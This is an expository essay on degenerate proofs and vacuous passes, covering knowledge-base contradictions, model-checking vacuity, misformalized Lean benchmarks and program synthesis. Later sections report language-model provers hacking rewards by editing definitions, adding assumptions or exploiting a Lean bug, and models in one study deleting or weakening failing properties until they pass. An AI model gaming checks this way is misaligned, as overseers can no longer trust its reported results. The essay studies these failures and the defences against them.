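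The method also found two contradictions in a fragment of OpenCyc, another common-sense knowledge base. One had a core of seven axioms, two of which confused temporal objects with geographical subregions. The other had a core of twenty, and its cause was less clear. Schulz and colleagues also tested the Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics. They generated 286,614 problems from its 146,700 formulas, gave E ten seconds for each, and found no contradiction. The difference is unsurprising, since people who build common-sense knowledge bases mostly assert their statements, whereas Mizar's contributors have to prove their lemmas.

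SUMO has kept growing, and Pease and Schulz later translated it into 2,094,675 formulas. They generated 45,387 subsets, and Vampire found a contradiction in one of them with a 120-step proof. The proof involved a cyclone in the Southern Ocean and the United Nations, which the axioms implied would have to be a gas. The error was in an axiom that anything located in an air stream is a gas, which should have used "part of" instead of "located in". Pease and Schulz say that a few such contradictions turn up each year as provers improve, and that people used SUMO productively before these were found. Parikh's theorem gives some reason to expect this, since a prover cannot construct a proof by explosion from a contradiction its search cannot reach, although the false axiom behind the contradiction can still do harm.

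### Properties that pass because nothing happens

A model checker takes a model of a system, such as a chip design, and a property the system should have. It explores the states the system can reach, and either confirms the property or outputs a run that violates it. For example, an engineer might check that at all times, if there is a request, a grant eventually follows. In a design that never sends a request, the "if" part is always false, so the property passes. An engineer who has disconnected the request line by mistake therefore gets the same result as one whose design works.

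The property is true of the faulty design, so a correct model checker will confirm it whatever order it explores the states in. The loophole is in the property or in the model of the design, not in the search order.

Engineers can test for this kind of pass automatically. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* uses the standard definition that a formula passes vacuously if it passes and some part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the result. The checker only has to try the least favourable replacement, because a formula that passes with that one would pass with any other. The least favourable replacement is "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number, counting the "if" half of a conditional as negated.

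In the example, the test replaces "a grant" with "false". The new formula, "at all times, if there is a request, something impossible follows", holds only if there are never any requests. It fails in a working design, which shows that the original pass was not vacuous in that part. If the line is disconnected, the new formula passes and the tool reports a vacuous pass.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that, in their experience, about one specification in five passed vacuously when engineers first ran a new hardware design through the checker, and every such pass came from a real fault in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. Purandare and Somenzi later checked 588 formulas on 88 models, and 470 passed. A thorough test that tried replacing every smallest part of each formula flagged 100 as vacuous, which is 17% of all the formulas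 and 21% of those that passed. Beer's original test replaces only one designated part and works only for a restricted class of formulas. It covered 411 of the 588 and flagged 34.

The thorough test also found real bugs that the original one missed. On a model of a floating-point multiplier, the original test reported no problems, but one property still passed with 20 of the 24 replacements that the thorough test tried. Those results led Purandare and Somenzi to an input left unset in the model and to a possible overflow in the exponent calculation.

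Not every report of vacuity is useful, though. Purandare and Somenzi's thorough test also flagged a correct property of the dining philosophers, a textbook model in which neighbours share chopsticks, only because the property could have been written more briefly. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty, Fisman and colleagues (2015) contradict Beer's report by noting that engineers do not regard every vacuity as a problem. They propose a narrower test, which takes the idea of a condition that never occurs and extends it to properties about sequences of events. In their experience, a vacuity found by this test always indicates a fault.

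A deeper objection is that the definition depends on the property's wording. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) points out that rewriting a formula without changing its meaning can change the verdict. For example, "A" means the same as "A and (A or B)", but replacing B with anything leaves the longer version's meaning unchanged, so whenever that version passes, it passes vacuously. Still, according to *Timed Vacuity*, most industrial model checkers include a vacuity test.

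Recent studies report lower rates. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), which verifies programs for industrial controllers, found 2 vacuous properties among the 207 it checked for vacuity, and left another 144 unchecked. In one of the two, the second of two pumps that should take turns never ran. In *HierSVA*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to write properties for 342 hardware modules. The share of properties that passed vacuously averaged 2.7% and ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across models. These lower rates don't show that vacuity has become rare, because Beer's figure describes first attempts at new designs, while the modules in *HierSVA* come from a library that engineers have already used in manufactured chips.

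### Ways to catch an empty proof

For a theorem prover, the easiest remedy is to check whether the finished proof uses the negated conjecture. If it doesn't, the axioms are contradictory and need repair. If it does, Pease and Schulz assume that the axioms used in the proof are consistent, an assumption that is also part of the University of Miami's procedure for students. The check requires only that the proof list its sources, and most modern provers produce such proofs.

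A smoke test checks for contradictory assumptions in advance by having the prover try to derive a falsehood from them. In *Simple contradiction proof*, the user malkovick (2022) found he needed one while learning the proof system for TLA+, a language for specifying software. He assumed that everything has a property P and that nothing does, and the tool accepted his theorem. Stephan Merz replied that the tool would also accept a proof of "false" from those assumptions. He advised suspicion whenever the prover quickly proves an obligation that looks complicated, but noted that a quick proof does not always mean the assumptions conflict. The crossover gives the same reason to recheck an easy proof of a hard theorem.

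In a large theory, a smoke test that finds no contradiction is weak evidence of consistency. Horrocks and Voronkov observe that checking consistency is harder than answering a query, because there is no query to focus the search. An axiom set may therefore pass a smoke test, then yield a contradiction on a user's first query. Schulz and colleagues test thousands of subsets, which focuses the search but still cannot establish consistency.

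To show that a set of axioms is consistent, a model finder tries to construct a situation in which they are all true. It can also search for a counterexample to a conjecture, which catches many false statements before anyone tries to prove them. But model finders work best when a small model exists. SUMO is far too large for them, and set theory, on which Mizar rests, has only infinite models.

Consistency also doesn't show that a formalization captures the intended meaning. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) took a small part of SUMO in a translation they knew distorted its meaning, and the result was provably consistent. The distortion showed up only when they added some plausible facts about particular individuals and ran theorem provers on the combination. They recommend routinely including such facts in consistency checks.

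Relevant logic, more radically, changes the rules of inference. In classical logic, one can derive any statement B from R and not-R by weakening R to "B or R" and then using not-R to eliminate R. Most relevant logics reject the last step, called disjunctive syllogism. They still allow one to infer Q1 from Q0 and "if Q0 then Q1", so they preserve the intended proof of Q10 but block the proof from R and not-R.

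But resolution is a generalised form of disjunctive syllogism. When a prover derives C from "C or x" and "not-x", it makes the inference that relevant logic forbids. Adopting such a logic would mean replacing the central rule of E and Vampire and losing many sound arguments that work by eliminating alternatives. It would also make the search harder in principle. A truth table can decide whether a formula without quantifiers is a theorem of classical logic, but Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that no program can decide this for several of the best-known relevant logics. For most purposes, it seems more sensible to keep classical logic and repair the axioms.

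### How far a filter moves the threshold

Each of these remedies is a filter that rejects some degenerate proofs. A search that continues after a rejection returns the shortest proof that the filter accepts, which may also be degenerate. Let d and m again be the lengths of the shortest degenerate and intended proofs, and let d′ be the length of the shortest degenerate proof that the filter accepts. The filter helps on tasks where m lies between d and d′. When m is greater than d′, the search still returns a degenerate proof, though a longer one.

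The Q10 example shows how small the gain can be. Suppose the axioms also include "Q10 or R", which adds nothing if R is already an axiom. The set-of-support prover can now resolve not-Q10 with "Q10 or R" to get R, then resolve R with not-R to get the empty clause. This takes two steps instead of eleven, so d is 1, d′ is 2 and m is 11. The proof has nothing to do with the chain from Q0 to Q10, but it passes the check that the conjecture is in the proof because it uses the negated conjecture. It would also pass if someone ran a model finder on the axioms used, because "Q10 or R" and not-R do not contradict each other.

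Without the extra axiom, a resolution prover cannot find such a proof, because resolution cannot weaken R to "Q10 or R". The set-of-support strategy then rules out such proofs completely, and d′ is in effect infinite. Many other proof systems do allow weakening, so a prover that used one could derive the two-step proof's missing axiom itself in one more line. In those systems, a filter that only checks whether the conjecture appears therefore lengthens the shortest degenerate proof by a few lines at most. In resolution, the increase depends on which axioms connect the conjecture to the contradiction.

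Large theories have many such connections. They also contain false axioms that can do harm without a contradiction. For example, one can prove from SUMO's faulty axiom about air streams that a bird in an air stream is a gas. The proof uses the conjecture, its axioms are consistent with each other, and every step is acceptable in relevant logic. According to Pease and Schulz, a proof that uses the negated conjecture is valid for the part of the theory it draws on. That is correct, but a user who wants to know about birds also needs the axioms to be true.

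In an experiment that shows the threshold moving, Schulz and colleagues deliberately damaged the Mizar library by deleting the assumption that something is non-empty or non-zero from more than 6,000 statements. One damaged statement implied that every natural number is non-empty, which is false in set theory because zero is the empty set. They generated 3,600 problems from the damaged library and ran E for thirty seconds on each. A script then repaired every damaged statement that a contradiction had exposed, and they ran E again.

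| Round | Problems with a contradiction | Newly exposed statements | Average proof time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,312 | 8 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 853 | 18 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 637 | 10 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 238 | 8 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 102 | 6 | 22.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 21.3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 27.7 |

Eight statements caused all 2,312 contradictions in the first round, and 226 of the proofs used only three formulas. After each repair, E found other contradictions, which generally took longer to prove. From the eighth round on, it found almost no contradictions, so the library was "effectively consistent" for E, although 3,590 of the 3,600 problems still contained a damaged statement. When Schulz and colleagues switched to Vampire with the same time limit, it found contradictions in 297 problems that E could no longer refute.

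This is better evidence about search order than the SUMO results, because the experimenters knew where the faults were and could see the prover reach the easy ones first. But the faults were all of one kind, and, as in the SUMO tests, there was no intended proof that the prover could have found instead of a contradiction.

*HierSVA* shows that properties can pass a vacuity test while leaving much of a design unchecked. On average, 82.1% of the properties that the language models wrote were true and non-vacuous. Yet the proofs depended on only 36.2% of the relevant design logic, and the properties caught 70.2% of the faults that Nie and colleagues planted. A true, non-vacuous property can still be nearly worthless if it describes a trivial part of the circuit. As modules became more complex, the share of the design that the proofs depended on fell from 75.5% for modules with no submodules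 to 5.9% near the top of the hierarchy. This fits the crossover argument, but good properties are also harder to write for complex modules, which would produce the same decline.

Nie and colleagues then let five of the models revise their work for up to seven rounds, with feedback from the model checker. The average scores for proof, fault detection and coverage all rose. But when a property failed, the models tended to delete it or weaken it until it passed, and their properties sometimes caught fewer faults than in the previous round.

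## Language models that prove the wrong theorem

Unlike E and Vampire, which keep a queue of clauses, a language model that proves theorems writes a whole proof, or a large piece of one, as text. Lean then checks the text. The probabilities the model assigns to different texts determine its search order, and training changes those probabilities. If a degenerate proof passes the check during training, the model becomes more likely to write similar proofs.

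### From a problem to a reward

Take the exercise of showing that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Four steps lead from the exercise to a reward:

1. A person or a language model translates the exercise into a formal statement and puts the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean can confirm that the statement is grammatical.
2. The prover reads the statement and writes a list of tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build the proof.
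3. Lean runs the tactics and passes the resulting proof to the kernel.
4. A script reads Lean's output and turns it into a reward, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In training, an algorithm then adjusts the model so that it writes texts like the successful ones more often. In a benchmark, the script just counts the successes.

A degenerate proof can arise at step 1, if the formal statement does not match the exercise, or at steps 2 to 4. The prover often writes the whole file, including the definitions around the theorem, so it may change what the theorem means. The script may also record a success for a proof that the kernel never checked.

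*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from a proof assistant as "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task. That description is nearly true of the kernel, but the reward depends on all four steps.

### Faults in the statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks that developers use to compare Lean provers: miniF2F (olympiad-style problems), ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises), FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. People have copied, translated and corrected some of them, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total.

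The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about places where Lean's arithmetic may differ from ordinary mathematics. Lean gives every expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is also 0. The audit found 1,518 divisions where nothing ruled out a zero divisor and 796 subtractions that might be cut off at 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues judged 55 of the warnings by hand and found that 42 were real and 13 were false alarms.

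A smaller group of 398 findings comes with a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample to the statement. Of these, 208 are in ProverBench, and most of those are axioms in the problem files, which a prover could simply cite. The totals don't give an error rate for Lean benchmarks, because several variants share the same faulty problems.

One of the faulty statements, from an earlier version of CombiBench, formalizes a hard olympiad problem about an infinite word W in the letters a and b. W repeats itself, and its smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n nonempty ubiquitous words. In ordinary notation, the full formal statement was:

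> For every word W in two letters that is infinite in both directions, every positive whole number n and every natural number N, if
>
> (a) 2ⁿ < N,
>
> (b) shifting W by N places leaves it unchanged, and
>
> (c) for every natural number N′ < N, shifting W by N′ places changes it,
>
> then there are n different nonempty words that are ubiquitous in W.

Hypothesis (c) should make N the smallest period. But 0 is a natural number smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places changes nothing, so (c) is false for every W. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof of about ten lines. It uses the fact that N is greater than 0 to apply (c) to 0, reaches a contradiction and concludes by explosion, so the same steps would prove any other conclusion. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 repairs the statement.

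### How faults change scores

To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, corrected the statements by hand, and gave both versions to two provers. The original statements were unprovable, so both provers solved 0 of 20. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Faults that make a statement unprovable therefore lower a prover's score.

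One unprovable statement in the audit concerns the quantity t² − 12t + 180, which equals 160 when t is 2. The formal version uses natural numbers, so at t = 2 Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0 and then adds 180. This makes the quantity 180 and the statement false.

Other faults raise scores. A ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The intended proof takes p = 13 and shows by counting that there can be only one Sylow 13-subgroup. The formal statement left out the requirement that p be a prime divisor, so a prover can take p = 1 and the subgroup that contains only the identity. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that provers had lower pass rates on a version of ProofNet that repaired such weakened statements, though they give no figures.

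The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a prover can solve half the problems in a sound 100-problem benchmark. If ten statements become unprovable and ten others become trivial, the prover loses about five successes and gains about five. It still scores about 50, but ten of those successes are now worthless because the statements are trivial.

Repairs cause another problem because evaluators make them separately. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a prover from the Chinese company Meituan, and where they judged a benchmark's formal statement inconsistent with the original problem, they substituted a version written by their own model. The substitutes may well be better, but two provers scored on the same benchmark may then have attempted different theorems.

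### Erdős problems with easy readings

Misformalization is harder to notice in an open problem because nobody knows what the intended proof looks like. In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 124, which asks whether sums of distinct powers of certain numbers include every large enough whole number. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked in the Lean community's chat whether this was significant.

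The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to check the formal statement. He also noted that the solution was very short, and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. He cited the theorem that even the shortest proofs of some provable statements are far longer than the statements. James Hanson objected that this theorem concerns artificial statements, and that nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson is right about the theorem, but Buzzard's suspicion was reasonable as a rule of thumb, and Hanson himself guessed that someone had written the problem down wrong.

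Before Hanson wrote, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, had explained that Erdős asked two versions. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors. The easier one, which Aristotle solved, comes from two obscure 1997 problem collections and includes the zeroth power, 1, among the powers. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it.

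Ammanamanchi and colleagues call Problem 124 a misformalization. Bloom's account suggests otherwise, since the Lean statement correctly expressed a question that Erdős had published. Any error was already in the informal problem. The proof was short partly because the problem was easy and, as far as Bloom knew, few people had tried it.

Provers can find such faults as well as exploit them. In December 2025, Boris Alexeev described in a guest post on the Xena blog how he had combined ChatGPT with Aristotle to formalize solutions to about ten Erdős problems with little human help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that work of this kind also exposed errors in existing formal statements, including a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480.

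The original wording of Problem 728 had a loophole. The problem was to determine whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than a fixed multiple of log n, and a and b are each at least a fixed small fraction ε of n. Setting a = n makes both products n! × b!, so the first always divides the second. The repaired problem rules out this answer by also requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n.

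Repairs like this are part of maintaining the website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. An AI system later solved Problem 728. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) lists the solution as autonomous but adds that the argument seems to draw on earlier work by Carl Pomerance.

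Feng and colleagues also measured how often an AI system answers the wrong question. In December 2025, they gave an agent built on Google's Gemini the 700 Erdős problems that the website then listed as open. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a second AI component discarded those that looked wrong. Mathematicians could reach a definite verdict on 200 of the remaining answers. They judged 63 of the 200 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had intended.

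The other 50 were valid answers to a misread or badly stated problem. Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning, because the agent had not received the website's list of conventions. The easy reading often led to a trivial solution, but not always. For Problem 75, the agent gave a correct, non-trivial solution to the problem as the website stated it. The website had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but his wording was flawed.

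Even a formal proof of a sound statement may settle less of a problem than a headline suggests. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) re-examines the nine formal statements that an earlier agent had proved, out of 353 taken from Erdős problems. The nine statements come from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. For the other three, it had settled only some parts, a variant, or two of three readings of the word "density".

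### Provers that exploit the compiler

A prover can also get a degenerate proof accepted when the statement is correct. Before version 4.20, a Lean tactic that searches the library for a useful result had a bug that, under certain conditions, left a gap in the proof. A second error stopped Lean before it warned about the gap or sent the theorem to the kernel. A script that looked only for error messages then recorded a success.

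Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. One of them concerns a matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. The prover unpacks the hypotheses in the ordinary way, then uses the faulty tactic for the one inequality that matters.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested the same prover on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, using two methods with 32 or 128 attempts per problem. In plain sampling, the prover makes each attempt independently. In tree search, it proposes intermediate steps in English, tries several proofs for each, and returns more often to high-scoring steps. A step's score depends partly on how many of its proofs compile.

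Vamshi and Yang then used Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof, and removed the proofs that depended on "sorry". Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for Meituan's prover, using a different and stricter check.

| Prover and method | Accepted at first | Failed the stricter check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32 samples | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| DeepSeek, 128 samples | 18 | 8 | 44% |
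| DeepSeek, tree search, 32 attempts | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| DeepSeek, tree search, 128 attempts | 44 | 19 | 43% |
| LongCat, old reward | 999 | 713 | 71% |
| LongCat, repaired reward | 702 | 203 | 29% |

Tree search could in principle make the problem worse, since a degenerate proof raises the score of its branch just as a genuine one does. It produced more degenerate proofs than sampling, but also more genuine ones, and at 128 attempts the share of degenerate proofs was nearly the same for both methods. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the problem to the search, and they are right not to, given the single run and such small counts.

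The figures for LongCat come from training. Around the 80th training step, the share of its proofs that passed rose suddenly. Wang and colleagues investigated and found that the script checked only whether the file compiled and the theorem's text was unchanged, so the model could edit everything else in the file. They sorted the tricks into nine classes. Four change what the theorem says, either directly or by redefining something it refers to. Two add an assumption that the problem does not give. The other three keep Lean from checking the proof in full.

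Wang and colleagues wrote a stricter check that parses the file and looks for such changes, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They compared the two runs on 1,024 training problems. The model trained with the old reward passed the old checks on 999 problems, but only 286 of its proofs passed the new check. The model trained with the repaired reward passed the new check on 499. So models can hack a reward that comes from a proof assistant, contrary to what Ulusan and colleagues wrote.

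These numbers also suggest that degenerate proofs displaced valid ones. If each model wrote one proof per problem, the repaired run gave valid proofs for at least 499 − 286 = 213 problems on which the old run did not. The old run failed its own checks on only 25 problems, so on at least 213 − 25 = 188 problems it returned an accepted degenerate proof where a model from the same starting point, with about the same amount of further training, found a valid one. The tests on SUMO and the Mizar library could not show this, because they had no intended proof for the contradiction to displace.

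### Checks on the proof and on the statement

The simplest defence is to have Lean list the axioms that a finished theorem depends on. This takes one extra line per proof and exposes gaps and added axioms. But it doesn't detect when a prover has redefined a term in the theorem, because the redefined theorem may have a sound proof.

Comparator also covers this case because it compares the definitions behind the statement as well as the statement itself. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately, in an isolated environment, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It then rechecks the whole submission with the kernel, so interfering with the first compilation doesn't help a prover.

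Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that comparator deals with faults like the one DeepSeek's prover exploited. Adamczewski and Bloom's description of the tool suggests that it should, since a theorem that never reached the kernel would be missing from the second run, and one that depended on "sorry" would fail the axiom check.

Checking a proof cannot fix a wrong statement. One way to test the statement is to let the prover try to prove its negation. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, when they translated a logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. Some agents tried to refute each statement before others built on it. Experts still spent about six person-months on the project. Among other recurring faults, they had to fix statements so loose that later results followed trivially.

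Refutation finds statements that are too strong but not ones that are too weak, because a weak statement is usually true. For the statement about periodic words, one has to keep the hypotheses and negate the conclusion. The ten-line proof then also shows that there are not n ubiquitous words. Since the same hypotheses lead to opposite conclusions, they must conflict. This is another form of smoke test, and it would not catch the exercise about groups of order 312, because the hypotheses there are consistent.

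Adamczewski and Bloom combined several of these defences in a benchmark for the research group Epoch AI. The benchmark has 68 conjectures from Erdős's problems, all open in August 2026. Fifty of the formal statements come from a public collection. Where it had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each. Where a problem was ambiguous, he picked the question closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. A model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, and comparator checks the result.

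A benchmark that accepts disproofs can reward a model for exploiting a misstated problem. For example, a = b = c = 0 would earn full marks on the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. This benchmark therefore depends on Bloom's review to catch such errors, and the early results suggest that the review worked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved two of the conjectures, and neither disproof used a slip in the wording. For Problem 1, about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, it built a counterexample from a sequence of specially constructed matrices. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems.

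Few benchmarks can have an expert read every statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models as reviewers by asking them to check 92 problems for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The model can help decide which statements a person should read first, but it cannot replace human review.

### Was shortness the cause?

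None of these studies compares the lengths of a degenerate proof and an intended proof of the same theorem, so none shows that a model chose the degenerate proof because it was shorter. The ten-line proof about periodic words is surely shorter than any intended proof would be, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not give a formal proof of the corrected statement for comparison.

Vamshi and Yang counted the tokens, or word fragments, that their provers wrote. With DeepSeek's prover, tree search used about 36% fewer output tokens than sampling for the same number of attempts, and it produced more degenerate proofs. Tree search also cut output by 35% with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, but that prover's accepted proofs all passed the axiom check. The counts cover all attempts together, so we can't tell from them whether the degenerate proofs were the short ones.

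Vamshi and Yang ran three provers in the same version of Lean, on the same problems and with the same search, and only DeepSeek's got degenerate proofs accepted. The trick takes the same number of symbols whichever prover writes it, so its length cannot explain the difference. Defining length by each prover's own probabilities would make the trick "shorter" for DeepSeek's prover, but that would only restate that this prover writes it more often.

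The Erdős cases can be explained without a preference for short proofs. Suppose an agent tries proofs in random order and can find only easy ones. On a hard open problem, it can succeed only if the statement has an easy reading. Most of its successes will then be degenerate. In Feng and colleagues' Gemini experiment, 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the intended problem, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a bias towards brevity.

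LongCat's results are harder to explain by lack of ability, because the model could have given valid proofs of at least 188 of the theorems. A likely cause is that the tricks worked so reliably. Suppose attempts at a valid proof succeed 30% of the time and a trick succeeds 95% of the time. Training will then favour the trick even if it takes twice as many words, because the reward counts successes.

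When Wang and colleagues chose examples for LongCat to imitate before reinforcement learning, they gave more weight to verified examples that were short or used few tool calls. To reduce length bias during reinforcement learning, they divided each answer's contribution by a fixed maximum length. Dividing by the answer's own length would have given extra weight to every token of a short successful answer. Both runs started from the same model at step 80, so repairing the reward was enough to change the outcome, whatever preference for short answers that model had.

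An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by planting a loophole in the checker and varying how much text a prover must write to use it, while keeping the loophole's success rate fixed. If length matters, the prover should use the loophole less as the required text gets longer, and should mostly stop once a genuine proof is shorter.

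## The smallest program that passes the tests

Unlike language models, some program synthesisers try short candidates first. A program synthesiser searches for a program that fits a description of what it should do. In the simplest kind, the description is a list of examples, each pairing an input with the right output. The user also supplies a grammar, which lists the variables, constants and operators a program may contain. The tool searches through the programs that the grammar allows, shortest first, and checks them against the examples. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) calls this enumerative synthesis.

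### Absolute values and squares

Suppose a programmer wants the absolute value of a whole number and gives the examples f(1) = 1 and f(5) = 5. The grammar has the variable x, the constants 0, 1, 2 and so on, a minus sign, and "if a < b then c else d". The search returns x, a program of one symbol. It fits both examples but returns −3 instead of 3 when x is −3. The intended program, "if x < 0 then −x else x", has seven symbols, counting "if … then … else" as one.

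Adding the example f(−3) = 3 rules out the program x, but the search now returns a six-symbol program such as "if x < 0 then 3 else x", which stores the answer to the only negative example. With a fourth example, f(−8) = 8, no program of six symbols or fewer fits, and every seven-symbol program that fits computes the absolute value.

Another programmer gives f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 4, with a grammar that has only x, + and ×. Both x + x and x × x fit these examples with three symbols. The search returns whichever it lists first, so the order of the operators in the grammar determines the answer. These two examples give no reason to call either program degenerate. A third example, f(3) = 9, rules out x + x, whereas f(3) = 6 would have ruled out x × x.

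### The case for short programs

The preference for short programs has a mathematical justification. Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any efficient method that always finds a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with its observations is a learning algorithm in the sense Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. Roughly, this means that, with high probability, it finds a hypothesis that is rarely wrong from a manageable number of examples.

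The argument relies mainly on counting programs. Suppose the inputs in the examples are drawn independently from one random source. Call a program bad if it gives the wrong output on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from that source.

1. A bad program fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m.
2. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits.
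3. The probability that any bad program of at most L bits fits all m examples is therefore less than 2^(L+1) × (1 − ε)^m.

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ [(L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

Suppose we accept errors on 5% of inputs and a 1% chance of being misled. Then 661 examples are enough if the search covers programs of up to 40 bits, and 1,493 are enough if it covers programs of up to 100 bits. There are few short programs, so one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. With only three or four examples, as in the cases above, the bound guarantees nothing useful.

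Even with a million examples, the bound covers only fresh inputs from the same source. If that source produces only positive numbers, the program x is never wrong on it, and the bound correctly certifies x. But it doesn't protect a programmer who also wanted negative numbers handled. The bound applies even less well to the tests in a software project, because people choose them by hand instead of drawing them at random from the inputs users will supply.

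The argument does not depend on shortness either. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to treating results of this kind as a proof of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer simpler explanations. The derivation supports the objection, because step 2 uses only the number of programs. Anyone who fixes a list of 2^(L+1) programs before seeing the data gets the same bound, however long the programs are.

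### Examples from an oracle

In the absolute-value case, somebody had to think of trying −3 and −8. Counterexample-guided synthesis automates this step. It needs a full specification, such as "f(x) is never negative and is always either x or −x", and an oracle, which is a procedure that can check a program against the specification. The tool then repeats three steps:

1. The learner finds a program that fits the examples so far (at the start there are none).
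2. The oracle either proves that the program meets the specification, in which case the tool returns it, or produces an input on which it fails.
3. The learner adds that input, with the right output, to the examples.

As long as the specification is right, the tool never returns a degenerate program. Such programs still slow the search, because each one the learner proposes uses up a round. Padhi and colleagues measured how this slowdown changes with the grammar. They gave five tools 180 problems that ask for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop runs and helps prove the program correct. Each tool tried every problem with six grammars, from one that allows only equalities to one with full integer arithmetic, and had thirty minutes per attempt. As the grammars grew, every tool began to fail on problems it could solve with a smaller grammar. When the grammar gained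 multiplication by constants, the solver CVC4 failed on 21 such problems.

A richer grammar could cause this in two ways. It gives the tool more programs to search, and it contains more wrong programs that happen to fit the examples. The number of rounds, which Padhi and colleagues recorded for a tool called LoopInvGen, helps to separate the two. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem, and the run with the richer grammar did worse in 65% of the pairs. Among those pairs, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67%, which points to the larger search alone, and rose in 27%, which points to overfitting, meaning that the learner proposed more programs that fitted the examples but not the specification. On one problem, the tool needed 19 rounds and a third of a second with a small grammar, but 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest.

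Padhi and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid this entirely. For any number m, if the grammar is rich enough, every learner has some solvable problem that it cannot solve with m examples.

Their remedy is to search several grammars at once, trying programs of k symbols from a grammar of c symbols in increasing order of c^k. Programs of five symbols from a grammar of four (4⁵ = 1,024) therefore come before programs of four symbols from a grammar of ten (10⁴ = 10,000). Writing k symbols from a vocabulary of c takes about k log₂ c bits, so this orders programs by their length in bits, which is also how the Occam bound measures length. With this change, LoopInvGen solved more problems than the winner of the 2018 competition for such tools and was five times faster on average. The overfitting here comes from the number of wrong programs that fit, and measuring length differently reduces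 it.

### Repairs that delete the feature

Automatic program repair starts with a program that fails some of its tests. GenProg, an influential early tool, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, recombines the more promising results, and stops when a patched version passes every test. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 of them produced the right outputs on the test inputs. The others had passed because of faults in the testing scripts. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, GenProg used the patched version of PHP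 to run the testing script, so a patch could pass by crashing the script.

Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 were equivalent to making a single deletion or inserting a single command that exits a function or the program early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could remove the feature without failing any test. One patch deleted a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a known security hole. GenProg produced a correct patch for only 2 of the 105 bugs.

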